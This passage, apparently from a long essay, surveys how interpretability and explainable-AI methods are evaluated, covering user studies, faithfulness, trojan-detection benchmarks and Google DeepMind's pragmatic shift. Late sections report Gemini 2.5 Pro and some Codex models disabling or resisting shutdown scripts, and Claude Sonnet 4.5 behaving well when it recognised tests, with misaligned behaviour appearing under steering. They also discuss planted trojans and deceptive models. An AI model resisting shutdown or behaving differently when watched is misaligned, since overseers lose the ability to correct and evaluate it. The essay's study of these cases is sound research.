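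Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided more of the flaws usually blamed for null results. They showed 200 people random-looking curves, each with either a peak or a valley added. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and those with an added valley in Class B. The random part of each curve had its own peaks and valleys, so people needed a highlight to find the added one. The highlight did not reveal the class.

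Participants could not rely on prior knowledge the way they might when recognising an animal in a photograph. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. The researchers generated the highlights from the known location of the peak or valley, so they could control the highlights' accuracy. For some groups, they moved the highlight so that it only partly overlapped the correct region. Afterwards, they asked all participants what pattern the AI used.

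| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Crowdworkers did significantly better with perfect highlights than with highlights that overlapped with the perfect ones by 70% or less. So crowdworkers can be suitable readers, and prediction tasks can detect some differences between explanations.

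Even perfect highlights, however, left many people close to the 50% they would have got by guessing. Suppose that 42% of this group worked out the rule and scored 95%, while the rest guessed. Their average would be:

0.42 × 95% + 0.58 × 50% ≈ 69%

The standard deviation of their scores would be about 24 points. The actual figures were 69.0% and 23.7 points. Other mixtures would fit too, but the scores did form two clusters, one high and one near chance, so perfect highlights apparently helped some people a great deal and others hardly at all.

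This only partly supports premise 3. The highlights were correct, the participants needed the information, and the test was sensitive enough to detect differences in accuracy, yet a large share of people did not benefit. Every group saw highlights of some kind, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much better highlights are than no highlights. A defender might reply that people needed to know what to look for in the highlighted region. That would be easy to test by giving one group a sentence of instruction.

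### Weak designs also produce false successes

The faults that make null results hard to interpret make positive results just as hard to interpret. Researchers who reject null results from studies with no placebo should also reject positive results from such studies.

Many of the studies' faults favour the methods being tested. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers with human evaluations did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used tests that only a very bad method would fail. They simply asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that was obviously worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors.

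*Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* found a similar problem in medicine, where evaluations seldom test for statistical significance and so reach overly optimistic conclusions. Publishing habits probably add to this bias. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) observes that computer science often discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers offer nothing new. The published record may therefore contain too few null results, so correcting for bad studies could make the methods look worse than they do now.

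### Keeping the argument testable

A defender of an explanation method can easily blame the study after any null result. If crowdworkers don't benefit, the defender can say the study should have used experts. If experts don't benefit, the defender can say they already knew what the explanation told them. If people can't predict what the model will do, prediction was supposedly the wrong task, and if their decisions don't improve, the AI's advice was supposedly too influential. Each of these objections is right about some experiments, but if a defender always has another one ready, no result could count against the claim that the method works.

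Critics of user studies can cause the same problem. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* says that dozens of position papers have described what the field lacks, often too vaguely for researchers to tell whether they have supplied it. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that evidence could prove wrong.

The best reply to the charge is to turn the objection into a prediction. "The study should have used experts" becomes "experts will do at least 5 points better with these explanations than without them", which the next study can test. Before that study begins, the researchers should commit to four things:

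- The smallest effect of interest. If the data rule out a gain of that size, they will accept that the method doesn't provide it.
- The reader. They should say who the explanation is for and what those people need to know already.
- The task and its measure. They should choose one main score, to avoid the choice between error and bonus that arose in the pension experiment.
- The stopping point. They should fix the number of participants and also the number of times they will redesign the study before they give up.

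Without a limit on redesigns, even a useless method will eventually appear to succeed. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless method has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant gain in any one study. Over ten independent studies, the chance of at least one such gain is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

If journals then publish only the success, readers will never know about the other nine.

Such commitments helped Baer and colleagues interpret the results of their experiment on curves. They registered their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. They treated a 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, as the threshold for a meaningful difference. They could then conclude that reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% lowered people's accuracy by less than 10 points. For the reduction from 100% to 85%, the estimated drop was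 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with no drop or with one above 10 points, so they reported this comparison as inconclusive.

The research group with the highlighting technique could likewise name moderators who screen hotel reviews as its readers and ask them to edit reviews until the classifier changes its verdict. One group would see the technique's highlights, another would see random highlights, and a third would see the word list that helped people so much in the hotel study. The researchers would measure how many verdicts each group flips after the explanations disappear, and would agree in advance that a gain of less than 5 points over random highlights isn't worth further work.

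If moderators who studied the word list flip many more verdicts than those who saw random highlights, nobody can blame the study's design for a null result. If the technique's highlights then miss the 5-point threshold, and there is enough data to rule out a gain of that size, the group would have to accept that the highlights don't help moderators with this task. It could still propose another use for them, but would need new evidence for that use.

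## The case that explaining models to people is the wrong goal

A research group that tests its highlights on suitable readers and still finds no worthwhile gain could draw a much broader conclusion than that the highlights failed. It could decide that nobody should be trying to explain large models to people. The argument would be:

1. Explaining models to people is worth pursuing only if it improves what people can do.
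2. It has not improved what people can do.
3. It will not do so in future, because models keep growing and human capacity doesn't.
4. Therefore researchers should put their effort elsewhere.

The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that the effort would achieve more elsewhere.

Null results are direct evidence only for premise 2. But critics of interpretability have made four other claims that people often run together with this argument and with one another:

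- The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is a means to other ends, and that people can reach those ends without it.
- Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that judging explanations by human intuition favours methods that explain only simple mechanisms.
- Casper also argues that interpretability research depends on too much human labour to work on large models.
- Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement measures an explanation's plausibility and not its faithfulness.

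### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it correctly describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, then writes one for each of a model's decisions. Its explanations will probably sound convincing, but nothing ensures that they match the model's reasoning. A judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might take such an explanation for the model's real reason, which could be worse than having no explanation.

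They argue that people can't rate an explanation's faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Even if people perform better with an explanation, that doesn't show it is faithful. They imagine highlights that fall on random content words when a classifier is right and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the classifier chooses between two labels and is right 80% of the time. People who always follow it will also be right 80% of the time, while those who reverse its answer whenever punctuation is highlighted will be right every time. But they will have learned nothing true about which words the classifier used.

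This claim would hold even if every user study had succeeded. People in the age-guessing experiment rated random blobs favourably, which supports the claim, but null results on performance don't add much. The linear classifier's weights in the hotel study were exactly faithful, yet they didn't help people predict its verdicts. People's performance can therefore be a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful, whether they do well or badly.

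Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from the input and an explanation, is a partial exception. If an explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers can measure how often its outputs match those of the model it explains. For other explanations, they can use forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg treat as a way of making the same comparison, although a low score could be due to people's mistakes rather than the explanation.

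Explaining models to people can still be the right goal, and the judge needs a faithful explanation more than most readers do. The claim is about how researchers should check an explanation before anyone relies on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

Casper's claim about intuition is also mainly a criticism of evaluation. If researchers keep the methods whose results make sense to them, they will keep one that finds a "dog neuron" and may discard one that finds something strange but important. Casper checked the four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and thought none had connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers are a small sample, but null results fit his claim, since methods that looked good to their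 developers often failed when somebody measured what people could do with them.

Measuring performance removes only part of this bias. A person has to understand an explanation to predict with it, so a method that correctly describes a very complicated mechanism may still score badly. Casper would rather judge methods by engineering tasks.

### Interpretability as a science

Some interpretability researchers deny that a user's performance is the right measure of their work. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed that the field had no agreed standard of evaluation and had borrowed benchmarks from deep learning and user studies from human-computer interaction. They proposed another approach, modelled on natural science, in which researchers would make claims about a network much as biologists make claims about an organism, and others would try to prove them wrong.

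Olah and colleagues claim to have found a circuit, a small group of connected units, in the image classifier Inception V1. Some units respond to dogs' heads facing left and others to heads facing right. Over several layers, the two pathways inhibit each other, and later units combine them and respond to heads facing either way. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. For instance, cutting the left-facing pathway should make the later units respond less to heads facing left. Researchers could check this prediction on the network itself, without scores from crowdworkers. Olah and colleagues had planned this test for the dog circuit but had not run it when they published.

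They accept that claims about circuits are much smaller than claims about a whole model's behaviour, but hope researchers can eventually build the larger claims out of the smaller ones. They also point out that scientists made little use of the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one. This shows that an instrument can prove useful after a slow start, though many other neglected instruments presumably were not useful.

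Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, add that a young field often doesn't know which numbers to trust. In their work on sparse autoencoders and related methods, summary statistics made one technique look promising until they inspected the features and saw that the numbers were misleading. User studies have a similar problem. In the experiment with random-looking curves, the average score described neither the people who did very well nor those who were close to guessing. But Olah and Jermyn warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work too, and that a striking saliency map may mostly show the structure of the original image.

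This defence defeats premise 1 only if the premise is about lay readers. If an explanation lets a researcher correctly predict the effect of an edit, it has improved what a person can do. And few of these researchers want knowledge alone. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) thinks that the structure inside networks would be worth studying even if safety were less pressing, but he describes safety as the goal. Interpretability would fail by that standard if it never helped anyone make a model safer, even if it produced many true statements.

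### Which people have failed to benefit

Premise 2 is about people in general, but several kinds of people read explanations. An end user acts on a model's output, as a doctor does, or is affected by it, as a loan applicant is. A developer builds or repairs a particular model. A researcher studies how models work, often for months, and can follow up an explanation with another experiment.

The null results apply most directly to end users, because the crowdworkers who guess ages or judge reviews are standing in for them. But end users also need explanations for reasons other than making better decisions. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, notes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which prevents lenders from using opaque models for them. Refused applicants need to know the reason so they can contest the decision, and the lender's staff need to know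 it so they can answer for the decision. None of the experiments on ages or reviews measured whether explanations help people do either.

Accountability is a reason for a lender to explain its decisions, but it doesn't justify using a method that gives false explanations. A plausible but unfaithful explanation might appear to meet the legal requirement while leading the applicant to correct the wrong thing. If no available method is faithful enough, the lender would do better to use a simpler model that its staff can check.

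There is less evidence about developers. Many participants in the dog-breed experiment had trained a model before, but most of the explanations didn't lead people to reject the faulty classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a finding by Kaur and colleagues that even experts tend to trust explanations too much.

For researchers, the inference is weaker still. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a method would help researchers. A null result from a study of researchers with 80% power should lower this to about 17%. Suppose instead that the study used crowdworkers, and that a method that helps researchers would still produce a null result with crowdworkers 70% of the time because they lack the training to use it. Then:

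P(helps researchers | null result with crowdworkers) = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%

The 70% is a made-up figure, and the right one depends on why the method failed. SHAP's scores lacked the information people needed to predict furniture prices, and expertise couldn't have supplied it, so that failure applies to researchers too. Participants who couldn't remember a linear classifier's weights would probably have done better if, like a researcher, they could have looked at the weights and studied them for a week.

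Even for lay readers, premise 2 is too strong. The 40-word list helped people change BERT's outputs, and photographs helped them predict what activates a unit in a vision model. A more accurate premise would be that most methods have helped most readers very little on the tasks researchers have tested.

### The record among researchers

Because there are so few controlled experiments on researchers, both critics and defenders base their arguments on what the field has achieved. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) conclude that more than a decade of work on mechanistic interpretability has brought almost no returns. This research tries to identify the particular units and circuits responsible for a model's behaviour.

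Besides feature visualisation and saliency maps, they point to three cases. In one, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a unit of BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In another, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that seemed to perform one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The third is sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

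These methods failed when experts used them, so the failures are stronger evidence against laboratory interpretability than the user studies are. The failures would matter even without those studies. But Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour one way of understanding models, representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many units. Their evidence supports moving effort from one kind of interpretability to another, not giving up on explaining models to people.

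*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a much more favourable account. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed an attribution method and used it to build an image classifier that was among the best of its time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. Studies of how models represent word order helped develop the methods that let today's models handle very long inputs.

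In these examples, people learned something about a model and then built a better one, contrary to premise 2. But without a comparison group, nobody knows whether they would have made the improvements anyway. Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability. On that definition the field has clearly been useful, but the successes of informal analysis aren't evidence for the specialised methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise.

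Potts concedes more about safety, writing in August 2025 that he still had no success story to offer. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and changed its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals did not contribute.

### Growing models and limited readers

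Premise 3 combines a claim about reading explanations with a claim about producing them. Casper's point about labour concerns production. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports that its researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million features would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. A billion would take more than 8,000 years.

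Casper suggests that people should screen interpretations instead of generating them, and he is clearly right that they can't generate them by hand. Null results from user studies don't support this claim, because the participants received finished explanations. The claim also doesn't imply that people shouldn't read the interpretations. Anthropic already uses an AI system to label features, and a person could then read the few labels that matter for a particular question.

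The claim about reading needs a different argument, which Hendrycks and Hiscott offer. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, and a paragraph that a person can keep in mind fills less than a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible without losing anything important, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will therefore leave out unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

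This is a strong argument against explanations that are both short and complete, but people can often use incomplete ones. The word list in the hotel study was useful even though it came from an imperfect imitation of BERT. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some inputs, and want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input.

Incomplete explanations are much less useful to someone who needs a guarantee. One commenter on *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, a post that defends the goal of fully understanding networks, points out that answering even a single question with certainty can require knowledge of the whole model, because a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere that could overturn the answer.

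There is little direct evidence on whether larger models are harder for people to understand. People predicted what activates single units about equally well across nine vision models of different sizes. But the language model Chinchilla is nearly 800 times as large as the biggest of these, and knowing what activates one unit is a small part of understanding a model.

Defenders also hope to reduce how much a person has to read. Olah expects that features will turn out to form families, such as detectors of the same curve at different angles, so that people could understand a large network as they would a large but well-organised database. He calls these ideas extremely speculative. The post on an ambitious vision reports more concrete progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. The new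 approach explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and people can often understand the result in a day. However, it requires training special models from scratch and can't by itself scale to the most capable models.

Some leading researchers doubt that full understanding of models will come soon enough. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founding figure in mechanistic interpretability, thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains his team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Nanda's reasons are technical barriers and the speed of competition, not crowdworkers' scores in user studies. Premise 3 could also be true without making explanation pointless. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model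 complexity?*, accepts that explanations may never catch up with models but considers this less of a problem than it seems.

### Models that teach people

Premise 3 also treats human capacity as fixed, although people can learn. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach people about itself through conversation. The model would track what a person knows and misunderstands, choose its explanations accordingly, and offer help without waiting for the right question. The person would come to understand the model better.

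For example, a chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It could then introduce an unfamiliar concept through increasingly difficult puzzles and answer the player's questions. The four grandmasters who improved after studying AlphaZero's concepts were given only positions and moves, so interactive teaching may produce larger gains.

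Kim and colleagues would test the teaching by prediction. If a model has been explaining which answers it rates as good, the person would predict its ratings of new answers. Scoring these predictions against the model's actual ratings protects against a teacher that is merely convincing. This is another test of simulatability, so a null result would still be possible.

Such experiments would be hard to run because people's replies in the conversations become part of the explanation method. No two participants receive the same explanation, so researchers can't easily repeat the study or isolate what helped. Language models could stand in for people during development, but Kim and colleagues accept that the final test has to involve people.

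They also acknowledge that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and that a deceptive model might mislead the person it is teaching. One way to detect this would be to alter the model's internals during the conversation and check whether its explanations fit the changes. For high-stakes uses, they generally prefer methods that inspect a model without relying on its cooperation.

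The proposal gives a reason to doubt premise 3, but its examples are hypothetical. In the 2018 experiment with photographs, feedback alone greatly improved people's predictions. A fair test of conversational teaching should therefore give the comparison group the same number of examples, with feedback but no conversation. Otherwise researchers might credit the teacher with what people could have learned from practice.

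### Other means to the same ends

If explanations serve some further purpose, researchers can ask whether something else would serve it better. A bank that wants to know whether its loan model treats two groups equally can compare their refusal and default rates without explaining the model's reasoning. Similarly, Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity in medical models a problem only to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure the models work beyond their original setting and to help clinicians decide well. Explanation is the main strategy for dealing with opacity, but he also examines reliabilism, which bases trust on evidence that a model is reliable.

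Krishnan's claim supplies the argument's unstated premise, and it is the most damaging of the four claims to human-facing interpretability. Null results support it somewhat, because they suggest that explanations often serve their purposes badly. But the claim also needs evidence that the alternatives work well for each purpose, which null results don't provide. It could be true even if explanations helped people a great deal.

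This argument is weakest where nobody can say in advance what to test. The bank can compare two groups only after someone has thought of comparing them, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations because people can't fully list their goals. The difficulty of listing every test is a reason to want good explanations, but existing methods also do badly at revealing faults that nobody suspects, as the experiments with hospital tags showed.

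Deception is harder for the alternatives to handle. Amodei compares testing a model's behaviour for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He wants something like an MRI scan that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other problems from a model's internals, and in 2025 he expected one within five to ten years. He feared that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to arrive in time, so he wanted researchers to speed up. He heads a company that hopes to profit from interpretability, but that doesn't affect his point about deception.

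Amodei has specialist readers in mind, and interpretability can be useful to them even if laypeople can't follow it, just as a medical scan can be useful even if the patient can't read it. A crowdworker's failure to learn from a heatmap is therefore very weak evidence about whether interpretability can help specialists. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

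Anthropic has tried a small version of Amodei's scan. One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively. He doesn't say how well the same teams would have done without the tools, and anyone choosing between interpretability and its alternatives would need to know that.

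## Judging interpretability by downstream tasks

The teams that searched for Anthropic's planted flaw could check their answers, because the people who planted it knew what it was. Finding such a flaw and removing an unwanted behaviour from a model are both downstream tasks, practical jobs that an interpretability tool should help with. Several researchers want the field to judge its tools mainly by how well they do such jobs. By that standard, a tool that reliably finds flaws would be worth having even if crowdworkers could not use it to predict a model's output.

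### What researchers measure and who reads the explanation

Researchers can judge tools by practical results and still use human readers. They choose whether to measure understanding (usually tested by prediction) or a practical result, and whether a person or a machine reads the explanation. Experiments exist for all four combinations.

| | A person reads the explanation | A machine reads the explanation |
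|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | Arora and colleagues: crowdworkers predict how a classifier labels hotel reviews | Poché and colleagues: language models predict another model's output |
| **Practical result** | *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*: people identify what triggers a planted fault | Chen and colleagues: a neural network detects whether a model learned from faulty data |

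The choice of measure can determine whether a study finds that an explanation helps. In the hotel study, the word list helped people change BERT's verdicts but not predict them. The research group with the highlighting technique could therefore switch to a practical task and keep its crowdworkers. Replacing the crowdworkers with a machine would need a separate justification.

### Casper's engineering standard

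Casper proposed in 2023 that researchers should judge an interpretation by how useful it is. If a researcher visualises a unit in a vision model and sees something like a dog, Casper counts this as a hypothesis. Even if photographs of dogs also activate the unit, Casper thinks the evidence is too weak, because the unit could be doing something more complicated. He wants the researcher to use the interpretation, for example by removing the unit and testing how the network behaves without it.

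A numerical score doesn't satisfy Casper unless it relates to a real use. Researchers sometimes score a method on the same quantity they built it to optimise. Most also invent their own tests, so they can choose one that makes their method look good. Casper admits he has relied on weak measures himself.

He accepts three kinds of engineering task:

- Working with the model's inputs. The tool helps someone predict how the model will handle unusual inputs, for example by finding some that make it fail.
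- Working with the model itself. The tool guides edits that change what the model does, such as removing a hidden behaviour.
- Replacing the model. The tool reveals enough about how the model works for someone to build a simpler system that does the same job.

In the hotel study, participants who edited reviews to change the classifier's prediction did a task of the first kind. Casper's list suits developers and safety researchers better than a refused loan applicant, who can't edit or replace the lender's model.

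### A test with twelve planted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and six colleagues built a benchmark around the first kind of task. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training data, about one image in 3,000 for most trojans. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The trojans had three kinds of trigger, with four trojans for each.

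| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the example worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted onto any image makes the answer "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| Style | Any image redrawn in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream" | 100% |
| Natural object | A fork in the photograph makes the answer "cicada" | 30.8% |

The researchers tested nine methods that construct images to push the network towards a chosen output. If the network outputs "bullfrog" for any image containing a smiley, a successful method should produce something that looks like a smiley. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, people picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

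No single method led people to the right trigger more than 50% of the time on average. TABOR, a method designed to recover trojans, did poorly, as did two versions of feature visualisation. A third version, which encodes the image differently, was among the better methods. No method worked in general for the style triggers. The group that saw all the images did best, but not by a significant margin.

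With 100 people in each group, the results for single trojans are fairly rough. The standard error for a group that is guessing is about 3.3 points, so a group had to score about 19% on a trojan before the researchers could distinguish its score from guessing. Two methods that both score near 50% would have to differ by about 14 points before the researchers could conclude that one was better.

Asking people to rate the images would have shown which ones looked clear or sensible, but people in the age-guessing experiment rated even random blobs favourably. Ratings would be particularly misleading for visualisations of units deep inside the network. Such an image may show something recognisable that has little to do with the trigger, and a person who doesn't know the trigger can't tell. Casper's team knew the triggers, so it could establish that these images helped less than images made for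 the network's final answer, and that every method had trouble with the same kind of trojan.

The ranking of methods deserves some caution. Casper helped develop all three methods that the team names as the best, and the team designed two of them after seeing the third beat the other existing methods. A fairer comparison would use new trojans, preferably made by someone outside the team. Also, no group answered without images, so the 12.5% baseline assumes that people without images would choose each of the eight options equally often. The placebo group in the Airbnb experiment showed how far people's answers can depart from such a baseline.

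The benchmark is easier than real debugging for two reasons. It provides a list of eight options, which a developer looking for a real fault doesn't have, and Casper's team points out that networks learn planted trojans unusually strongly. Still, the team thinks it is unclear how strongly a failure on the benchmark counts against a tool, since 12 trojans cover only some of the ways a model can fail.

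### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its ultimate goal is that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) should turn out well for humanity. Nobody can measure progress towards that directly, so the team recommends working as follows:

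1. Choose a more specific goal that would help, which the team calls a North Star. One example is being able to identify the hidden goals of powerful future AI systems.
2. Find a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for this goal. For hidden goals, researchers can train a model to have a known goal and ask colleagues who don't know it to discover it.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Develop new methods only when these have failed.

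The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star, their larger goal. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the new strategy, an objective task helps researchers avoid fooling themselves about whether a finding is true, but a true finding can still be useless, so the task also needs a link to the larger goal.

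One of the team's investigations shows why it starts with simple methods. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that this apparent self-preservation was confusion, because Gemini could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

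### What reconstruction scores did not reveal

The Google DeepMind team says it learned the value of proxy tasks from its work on sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder loses some information when it reconstructs a language model's activations. During 2024, the team judged autoencoders largely by how well the language model still performed using the reconstructed activations, for a given number of active features.

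The autoencoders' scores improved, but nobody knew how to interpret them. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great achievement but was never realistic. If an autoencoder preserved 95% of a model's performance, the missing 5% might be unimportant, or it might include exactly what an auditor needed to see. The team had hoped autoencoders would provide an interpretable description of any activation, but it reports that in the first six months after the paper that inspired this work, it learned little about whether they could.

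Practical tasks were much more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier based on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also gave poor results when researchers used them to remove particular knowledge from a model. They seemed better for detecting personal information in text, but not when the data were only in English.

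Autoencoders were better at revealing things nobody was looking for. Researchers studying why language models make up facts came across features that seemed to activate when the model had information about the person or thing being discussed. By changing the strength of these features, they could make the model invent an answer instead of responding "I don't know," or give that response to simple questions.

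The team concluded that autoencoders are powerful tools for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. The team therefore gave autoencoders a lower priority. Reconstruction scores could not have supported either part of that conclusion. Attribution methods showed roughly the opposite pattern in the experiments with hospital tags, where they could confirm a suspected problem but were poor at revealing one that nobody suspected.

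### Steering a model that recognises tests

The other main case comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release. Google DeepMind recounts that the rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one, so the score no longer showed how it would behave outside tests.

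A team led by Jack Lindsey used a steering vector to partly suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers typically make such a vector by recording the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, here one that suggests a test and one that doesn't, and taking the difference. When the team subtracted the vector from the model's activations during the tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

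The vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although in 2024 the Google DeepMind team would have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

Subtracting the vector may have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it, for instance because the vector could also contain concepts related to misalignment. The Google DeepMind team doubts that this happened here but thinks it is important to check. One could check by subtracting other vectors of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much. The choice of vector matters, because Lindsey's team found several that stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. The 8% is therefore good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but a poor estimate of how often Claude would misbehave in ordinary use.

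This success fits neither column of the table above, because nobody had to read an explanation. The Google DeepMind team describes it as an application of model internals, not a gain in understanding. It is a good reason to keep people who can work with internals, but it isn't evidence that explanations help their readers.

### Actionability as a criterion

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want a similar standard for the whole field, including work unrelated to safety. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability, and they count only actions that people would not have taken without those findings.

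They grade work by how concrete the proposed action is and how well researchers have validated it. If the research group says only that its highlights "could help moderators", it has proposed no concrete action. Advising moderators to overrule the classifier whenever the highlighted words have nothing to do with the hotel would be concrete but untested. If a trial then showed that moderators who followed this advice caught more fake reviews, the work would score well on both counts.

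A method that changes a model's behaviour also has to be judged against methods from outside interpretability. Researchers often compare a new technique only with other interpretability techniques, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They also want evidence that a result holds for other models and that an intervention leaves the model's unrelated abilities intact.

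Orgad and colleagues ask for experiments that measure whether explanations meant to help users let them decide better or faster. Their proposal keeps user studies but makes them harder to pass. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were criticised by at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

Their standard of validation is less strict in practice than it sounds. They count the study in which four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero as having both a concrete action and strong validation, even though it had no comparison group.

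### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

A score on a proxy task can keep rising after it has stopped reflecting the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model admits in its reasoning that it should lie. Suppose 90% of the lies in a benchmark come with such an admission. A detector that catches all of these lies and no others finds 90% of the total, which beats a detector that finds 70% of lies with or without an admission. If only 10% of a future model's lies come with an admission, the first detector will find 10% of them and the second will still find 70%.

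The team replies that researchers should keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, test their methods on different kinds of data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. If no decent proxy exists yet, the team usually advises waiting. For example, it thinks detecting deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words is extremely important, but it doesn't know enough about what such models will be like to study this productively.

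These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because researchers can test only for the kinds of lie they have thought of. The alternatives, reconstruction scores and participants' ability to predict a classifier's output, are also proxies. But researchers can at least argue about whether a lie detector's benchmark resembles the lies they fear, and a similar comparison is harder to make for a reconstruction score.

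### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, replied to the new strategy with a story about Venetian glass (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). By his account, the glassmakers of Murano were already making lenses for spectacles in 1600, which were enormously useful. In 1609, Galileo made a telescope with Murano glass, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because it could reveal ships hours before the naked eye could. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Anyone who judged lenses by their practical uses would have funded the spectacles and the search for ships, but not the observations of the sky.

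A reader objected that Galileo was already deeply interested in whether the Earth orbits the Sun, so his curiosity had a purpose. Bau agreed and added this to the story. The revised story supports research on important questions whose answers have no known use. This is a narrower claim than saying researchers should follow any curiosity they have.

Some interpretability findings also proved useful later. Potts mentions register tokens, whose discovery led to better vision models. But people remember the successes, and we can't tell from a list of them how many similar projects produced nothing useful.

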